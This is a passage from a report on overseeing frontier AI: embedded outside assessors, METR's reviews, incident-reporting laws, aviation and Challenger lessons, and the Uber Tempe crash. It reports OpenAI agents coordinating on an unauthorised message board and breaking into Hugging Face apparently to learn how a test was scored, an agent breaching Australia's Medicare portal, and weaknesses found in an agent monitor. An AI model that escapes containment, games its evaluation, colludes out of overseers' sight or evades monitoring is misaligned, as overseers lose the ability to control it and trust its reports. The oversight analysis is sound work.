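The other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

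Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

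These limits matter most for problems nobody has thought to ask about. A team with a fixed subject and a set of records can test a stated claim thoroughly, but it is much less likely to learn that an engineer switched off a monitor because it was slow, since that sort of fact comes up in a chat or a stray message. An employee who has to approach the assessors through the company also loses most of the benefit of talking to an outsider.

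Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which discourages refusals. As a different safeguard, Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the board committee that oversees safety will receive its findings unredacted.

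*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also set out principles for such assessments, including that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But delaying a finding that a safety test is badly designed protects nobody outside the company, so the agreement should set a date after which the assessor can publish whether or not the problem has been fixed.

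### Whether a guest can be independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside. Above all, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank examiner's authority comes from the law.

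The last point is correct, and it makes Anthropic's comparison with banking misleading. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports this and several disclosures by METR. METR took no money for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

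The social ties are harder to judge. Few people know how to assess the most advanced models, and most of them have friends or former colleagues at the developers. Independence rules as strict as those for financial auditors might exclude nearly everyone competent. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic despite such ties, but readers cannot tell whether it softened anything. A second evaluator with different funding and social ties could examine the same private evidence and report whether it agrees.

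Most deployers will never host a team of evaluators and don't need to. Two hospitals that use the same AI tool could each send the other an experienced nurse for a day to read the uncertainty log and ask staff what is missing. Each nurse should be free to talk to anyone and should send their notes to someone other than the manager who runs the tool.

### What three reviews added

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling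 out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the conclusion matters because assurance based on a model's lack of ability weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic's models have been improving quickly. If the model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor may be safe too. METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

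The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated the speed of that improvement. METR's reviewers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR described the uncertainty as high and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

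The main measurement was an index that combines many test scores. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. That might mean the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do.

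METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

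METR's work also showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public about whether its pace of progress had doubled. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both wordings fit the same estimate, but someone deciding how urgently to act would respond to them differently.

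Readers still cannot check the central finding. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other developers. That is a real safety concern, since faster rivals would add to the danger, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could at least state which of its conclusions depended on the removed material.

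A day after the public version of METR's report came out, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. METR's report may have had little to do with the timing, because Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

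The third review investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it believed it had isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

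That finding about motive affects the remedy. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer. But agents trying to find out how they will be judged have a reason to break out of any test with secret scoring, which most tests have. The number of agents also matters, because a monitor that examines each agent separately could miss a plan spread across hundreds. However, METR inferred the motive from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, and models do not always write down what drives them.

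METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found weaknesses in the version that OpenAI was using up to 21 July. OpenAI reported repairing the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. They belong in an uncertainty log as an open question until somebody does.

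### Who must report what, and how fast

OpenAI and Anthropic invited these reviewers and can stop inviting them, but legal duties to report apply whether or not a company wants to report. The table lists the main duties for advanced AI as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
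| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to the national authority where the incident happened | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Mostly from December 2027, after the EU postponed the high-risk rules |
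| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific time limits for the last of these deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary and is a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. If their model is involved in an incident, signatories send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

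All these reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of a problem, so poor monitoring postpones them. A company that takes ten weeks to discover a fault can still report it on time. If the deadline runs only from when the company "determines" that an incident has occurred, a long legal review can delay the report further. There is less room for this delay if the deadline runs from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

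Few of the duties extend to near misses. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met that description. The EU counts an incident as serious only if it has directly or indirectly led to harm. Under the Code, developers report near misses mainly as supporting data, when they are already reporting an incident and have seen a related pattern.

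Authorities can also learn of open doubts from developers' own reports. Under SB 53, the largest developers send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office a report on each covered model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. These documents could include unresolved questions, but the developer decides how prominently to present them, and METR's reviews show how much a summary can leave out.

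The AI Act will impose an unusually broad duty on deployers, though the EU has postponed it. When deployers have reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty could work very well, or it could lead managers to avoid writing down their reasons for concern.

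Elsewhere there is often nothing comparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, chose the countries for its own analysis, so the share does not describe the world as a whole.

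### Three months without knowing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

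The delay mattered even though the effects were minor. The people who ran the portal did not know during those months that an AI agent had found a way in, so they could not look for the weakness, check whether anyone else had used it, or decide whether to warn patients. Activity logs are often kept for only a few months, so an investigation that starts late may never establish what happened. The government, which has to answer to the public, also could not judge for itself whether the effects were minor.

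Delayed reporting also hides patterns. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, before the July attack on Hugging Face. If a single office had received even a handful of those cases as they happened, it might have asked in June why OpenAI's agents kept getting out. This assumes that OpenAI had noticed the cases by then. If it hadn't, the failure was in monitoring, and a faster reporting rule would have made no difference.

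The American and European duties would have done little to help Australia. Nobody died or was injured, so under SB 53 the breach would have been reportable only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way that law describes. A developer that signed the EU Code would have to report a serious breach within five days, but to the EU rather than Australia. None of these rules requires anyone to notify the owner of the damaged system. A deployer or a government can partly fill this gap with contracts that, for example, require an AI supplier to report within 72 hours if its systems gain access they should not have, but these would not bind developers that haven't signed one.

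### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low an air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

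The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its analysts may telephone the person who filed a report for details. They then remove identifying information and add the report to a public database. If they spot a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

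Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that any such system involves and draw lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The aviation system and SB 53 overlap little on these choices.

| Design choice | SB 53 | Aviation reporting to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Oversight of catastrophic risk | Learning |
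| Who reports to whom | Companies to a state office | Individuals to an agency that cannot punish them |
| Type of event | Four listed kinds | Almost anything that bears on flight safety |
| How far the danger has gone | Mostly actual harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Anonymity | The state knows which company it is | NASA removes names after any follow-up call |
| What follows | Possible action by the state and a yearly summary without names | Alerts, bulletins and a searchable database |

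A country could reasonably have both compulsory reporting, for grave events that a company would prefer to hide, and voluntary reporting, for small surprises that no law could define in advance. But voluntary reports can't measure how common a problem is. As with the nurses in Edmondson's hospital units, a rise in reports may mean only that people have become more willing to report.

The aviation model would suit hospitals that share an AI tool better than it would suit AI developers. Thousands of crews fly the same approaches in similar aircraft, so a warning from one is useful to many, and nobody can easily guess who sent it. The same is true of hospitals that use the same tool. With such a channel, a nurse who saw Epic's sepsis model miss a patient could have warned hundreds of other hospitals years before the Michigan study. At an AI developer, perhaps five people saw a particular training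 run, so removing the reporter's name does little to hide their identity. Pilots also mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, whereas an engineer fears their employer and would need a law stating that a confidential report does not break their contract.

### Whether more rules can mean less control

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that regulation can make an organisation look better governed while it loses real control of its AI. Frimpong distinguishes formalisation (visible structures such as committees and policies) from control (the ability to change or stop what a system does), and proposes four ways that regulation could increase the first while weakening the second. New rules could spread authority across more departments, so that in a bank's lending system the technology, compliance, legal and data teams each own a part but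 nobody owns the decision. Organisations could create committees for show, with no power to block a release. Outside suppliers could gain control of a system while the organisation remains responsible for it. Finally, people who should intervene could fail to do so.

A bank could satisfy an auditor with a committee, a policy and a register of risks, and still have nobody able to switch off a faulty filter on a Sunday. Every extra required approval also delays a decision. If four departments each take two days to approve a rollback, one after another, the bank adds eight days to its response, which is far too long for many harms.

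Frimpong offers the hypothesis as theory for others to test, and presents no data showing that control falls when regulation grows. One of the mechanisms, buying AI from suppliers, also has a more obvious cause than regulation, because building AI would cost organisations far more. They would buy it under any rules. Regulation could even restore some control, for example by obliging suppliers to tell customers about faults.

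Requiring several people to approve a change slows the response to a fault, but a duty to report an incident within 15 days need not delay anyone who wants to stop the system immediately. Reporting does delay the repair when the same few engineers have to fix the fault and fill in separate forms for several authorities, each with its own definitions and deadline. Authorities could reduce that burden by accepting one shared form. An organisation can also assign the reports to someone who is not working on the repair, and state in its response plan that nobody has to wait for legal advice before switching a system off.

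An organisation can also test the hypothesis on itself by running the shutdown drill described earlier before and after it introduces a new set of controls. The drill measures the time from the first suspicion to the moment someone stops the system. If that time rises from 20 minutes to two hours, the controls have reduced the organisation's ability to respond, and the drill record will show which approval caused the wait.

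## How the process fails and how the failure shows

An organisation can keep an uncertainty log, monitor its system, listen to its staff and rehearse a shutdown, and still gradually stop responding to what it finds. The people involved often don't notice, because each step away from the standard is small and nothing bad follows.

Suppose a bank requires two engineers to check every change to its fraud filter. One day the second engineer is ill and the change is tiny, so the first engineer releases it alone. Nothing goes wrong, which makes the next exception easier. Within a year, without anyone having decided that one check is enough, the team asks for a second only when a change looks risky, and new staff learn this as the rule.

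The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the loss of a space shuttle. People gradually accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and a leak of hot gas past them could destroy the vehicle. On early flights, engineers found that gas was eroding the rings, which the design did not allow for. They recorded the damage openly, studied it and judged it acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NASA then took each safe return as further evidence that the judgement was right.

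On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the booster joints from sealing. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

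The original standard required people to show that a flight was safe. By then, after repeated delays to the launch schedule, the engineers instead had to show that this flight was unsafe, and they had little data on cold launches.

Vaughan found that competent people sincerely believed the launch was safe, because they had accepted damage for years and come to regard it as normal. She rejected the simpler explanation that managers knew the danger and took the risk anyway. If she is right, replacing the managers would have achieved little, since their successors would have inherited the same records, schedule and habits.

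### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from research on such failures and argue that all four now operate in the companies building the most capable AI models. Besides Challenger, they examine the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019.

**Production pressure** comes from deadlines and competition, which make every safety check look like a delay. In an AI company, as at NASA, the sign is that people urging caution have to prove their case while people urging speed do not. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to managers who are not responsible for the release date, and to have the authority to halt a release. They also want each stage of a release to require fresh evidence of safety, whereas releases usually go ahead unless somebody proves that they are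 failing. But a safety team that loses nothing when a release is late may delay too readily, so it too should have to give written reasons.

**False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Boeing argued to regulators that the MAX's new flight-control software had already performed well in a military tanker. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the airliner's version had key differences that nobody explained to pilots. An AI developer makes the same mistake if its main evidence for a new model's safety is the old model's clean record, or a good score on a test not designed to find the danger in question.

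In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison relays a similar warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Companies let systems act on such text with less and less human checking because doing so has worked before. A clean record is particularly weak evidence of safety here, because an attacker who finds a working method can use it everywhere at once.

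Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as precedent, requiring separate safety evidence for each more capable system, and holding a pre-mortem before release.

**Structural secrecy** occurs when information doesn't reach the people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding it. Specialists work in separate teams, and each layer of management passes on only part of what it hears. At Three Mile Island, operators had for years handled small faults with workarounds they did not report. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators did not know what was happening in the reactor.

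In an AI company, the sign of failure is a red-team finding that is reported but doesn't affect the release. An auditor can check for this in ten minutes by asking the person who approved a release to name its most serious open question, then asking the testers the same question separately. Barkett and colleagues propose written replies to objections, a route for escalation outside the management chain, and confidential incident reporting like that used in aviation. They also call for more research into the inner workings of models, because staff can only report problems they are able to detect.

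**Erosion of independent oversight** happens when a regulator comes to rely on the company it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether those models pass. The proposed remedy is to use outside evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation or money and can publish what they find. The proposal follows the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the industry and its regulator.

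Barkett and colleagues think this last mechanism may be the most advanced of the four in AI. But "erosion" is a misleading word for it, because AI developers never had a strong regulator. Outside scrutiny increased during 2026, when California's reporting duties began in January and the embedded assessors followed in the autumn.

### Checks for show, and questions nobody asks

Two further failures can occur even when an organisation appears to do everything properly. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, studied how checking can become a ritual in which inspectors confirm that a system of controls exists but rarely examine the work it is supposed to control. Kroll and colleagues cite Power's work in describing organisations that manage risk as an end in itself. Staff in such organisations fill in forms and hold meetings that do not reduce the danger.

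The best test of a check is whether it has ever changed anything. Suppose a review board has approved 60 releases in a row without conditions. If it normally objects to one release in 20, the chance of 60 straight approvals is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The board may be a formality, or teams may know its standards well enough to fix problems before review, in which case earlier drafts should show the fixes.

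An organisation can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Managers may fear that a written finding will be used against them in court or force them to stop something profitable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this avoidance from a lack of time. Avoidance is the more likely explanation when an organisation already has the data, could examine it with little effort, and looks only after somebody complains.

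### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, and the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no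 longer prevent a crash, even though braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

That left only the operator, who was alone in the car. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before impact.

Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, had sent executives and lawyers an 890-word warning. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

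Miller also described a near-crash in November 2017. He wrote a report and urged the team to investigate but, according to Packt, was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". This is a clear example of normalised deviance, because colleagues treated the frequency of the incidents as a reason not to investigate one.

Uber already had much of the information it needed. Its operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to simulate them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its disciplinary rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In autumn 2017 it also cut each crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It reasoned that a new tablet made the second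 person's main job, recording unusual events, simple enough for the driver to do. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Arizona's weak oversight also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there, when drugs may have impaired her judgement.

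Uber rarely carried out some of its precautions. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported an infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The count of 18 known offenders is therefore a poor measure of how common phone use was. If operators had used their phones on one shift in ten, a review of 30 randomly chosen shifts would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one case.

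Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, and by the time of the NTSB's report it was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car now carried two people, and Uber monitored their attention in real time. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The new software allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and it braked even when it could only make a crash less severe.

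In a simulation of the accident, Uber's revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The engineers knew which case it had to pass, so the simulation is weak evidence of how safe the software was in general. The second person and the checks on phone use needed no new software, and Uber could have had both in place in 2017.

It is less certain that heeding Miller's email would have saved Herzberg. He wrote about damaged cars and poor drivers, and in the published extracts he does not predict a pedestrian's death. A second operator busy recording events might also have missed Herzberg, though a driver is less likely to watch television beside a colleague. Five days is also a short time to reorganise a testing programme. But Uber could have parked the cars in a day, or put two of its 254 Tempe operators in each car by driving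 fewer hours. It could also have investigated the near-crash at any time since November.

### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. According to the newspaper, the company called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing. Sam Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

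OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), it said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left as head of preparedness.

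The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams each take responsibility for a subject such as biological risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. As of 18 August the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Critics think dividing the work was itself a mistake. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. The change also followed other reorganisations and departures at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had dissolved the seven-person team earlier in the year. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that in July it merged safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems,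 left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) added that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

This sequence fits either a company whose safety staff are losing their independence under commercial pressure or one that is moving its specialists closer to the researchers who train the models, where they might hear of problems sooner. OpenAI did accept a two-week delay in training that summer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and came with new security protocols. The pause is evidence that OpenAI does not always put speed first, although it came only after the incident.

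To judge the reorganisation, outsiders would need to know whether anyone examines risks that span more than one specialty. The Hugging Face break-in combined hacking skill, cooperation among agents and gaps in monitoring, and three specialists might each have found their own part tolerable. Jain may well examine such combined risks, but outsiders would also need to know whether Jain can stop a release that the head of research wants. OpenAI could answer both questions by publishing who made the decision on a recent model and whose objections could have blocked it.

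### The trouble with learning from disasters

Investigators studied Challenger, Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the Tempe crash so closely because they ended badly. Barkett and colleagues say they chose their three cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. This is a serious limit, because warnings and schedule pressure also precede many projects that turn out well.

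In a hypothetical set of 1,000 risky projects, ten end in disaster, nine of them after a warning. If 30% of the 990 successful projects (297) also had warnings, then about 3% of projects with warnings failed (nine of 306), compared with about 0.1% of those without (one of 694), so a warning would be very informative. But if 90% of the successful projects had warnings, the failure rate would be 1% with or without one, and a warning would not help predict failure. A researcher who studied only the ten disasters would see nine warnings in either case.

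False alarms are also a problem. Even in the first case, no disaster follows about 97% of warnings. Delaying every project that had a warning would be worthwhile only if a disaster were more than 34 times as bad as a delay, assuming that the delay always prevented the disaster. Preventing a death easily justifies an extra operator's wages by that standard, but preventing a minor fault may not justify holding back a useful medical tool for a month.

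Sometimes false alarms turn out to be less of a problem than feared. Uber's software originally delayed hard braking for a moment after it detected an emergency, to avoid braking hard for nothing. When Uber removed this delay after the crash, it reported no increase in needless hard braking, at least at 25 miles an hour.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge warnings. Miller's email seems prescient now, but without the crash it might have looked like the complaints of a manager who, as Gizmodo Australia reported, was about to leave for another job. People in the near-miss experiments showed the same bias, judging identical decisions more harshly after a failure.

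Leaving out the successes can also hide a danger. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The effect of cold became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights. All four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

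Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with drift in AI companies but does not prove it. They add that the full record of drift exists only after the failure, so waiting for proof means waiting for the disaster. This is a fair argument for taking modest precautions now, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that a company without a disaster is still drifting towards one.

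Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. However, the review gathered studies that had applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it was likely to find examples. Barkett and colleagues also address the objection that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They reply that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

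Their most useful reply is a test that could prove them wrong. It checks whether companies' safety policies change when new safety evidence appears, which would suggest learning, or loosen when a rival releases something, which would suggest drift. The loosened commitments described earlier include possible examples of drift, but the test requires examining every revision, including those that made the rules stricter. The old versions are public, so this work could begin now. To reduce bias, the people judging whether a revision is stricter or looser should not know which company made it or when.

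Barkett and colleagues also propose comparing the testimony of safety researchers who have left AI companies, but this is weaker evidence because people who resign in protest differ from those who stay. Interviews with a random sample of current and former staff would be better. News reports also need care. The OECD's public hazard monitor has an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, whose AI-generated summary presents the Preparedness team's dissolution as fact and leaves out OpenAI's denial. A researcher counting such entries would therefore treat the event as settled.

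Researchers could avoid the selection problem by choosing cases before anyone knew how they turned out. They could follow 400 AI releases and record, on the day of each release, who had to prove what, which doubts were open and who knew about them. They would also log every warning, including those that came to nothing, and what it took to act on each. A year later, other researchers who had not seen those records would count incidents and near misses, because disasters alone are too rare to compare. They would have to find these events without relying on staff reports, because the most open organisations would report more and so look the worst.

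Suppose half the releases showed signs of drift, and those releases had three times the incident rate of the others. The study might then find 30 incidents among the 200 releases with signs and 10 among the other 200, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If each group had about 20 incidents, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Signs an insider or auditor could check

Nobody has yet done such a study, so each sign below is a reason to look more closely. The last column gives an innocent explanation to rule out first.

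| Failure | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff repeat the same exception in release after release, or raise a safety limit after the system exceeds it | New evidence showed that the old limit was too strict, and someone recorded it at the time |
| Production pressure | Objectors have to prove danger, but nobody has to prove safety | The change is small and easy to undo |
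| False assurance from past success | The main evidence for a new version is the old version's clean record | The system and its users have barely changed, and someone would have noticed failures |
| Structural secrecy | The person who approved the release and the people who tested it name different open questions | Someone settled the testers' question after the tests, and can show how |
| Weak independent oversight | Reviewers depend on the developer for access, money or permission to publish | A second reviewer without those ties saw the same evidence and agreed |
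| Risk management for show | No review has ever changed, delayed or stopped a release | Teams fix problems before the review, and earlier drafts show the repairs |
| Choosing not to find out | Managers hold recordings or logs but open them only after a complaint | Someone else regularly checks a random sample |

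## Judging whether an organisation responds to uncertainty

An auditor who finds one of these signs knows that something may be wrong, but not how often. To learn how often an organisation responds properly to a doubt, someone has to pick individual concerns and follow what happened to each. Board members, auditors and regulators can all use this procedure, though they differ mainly in how much time they have and whether they can force people to hand over records.

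### Tracing concerns from first mention to closure

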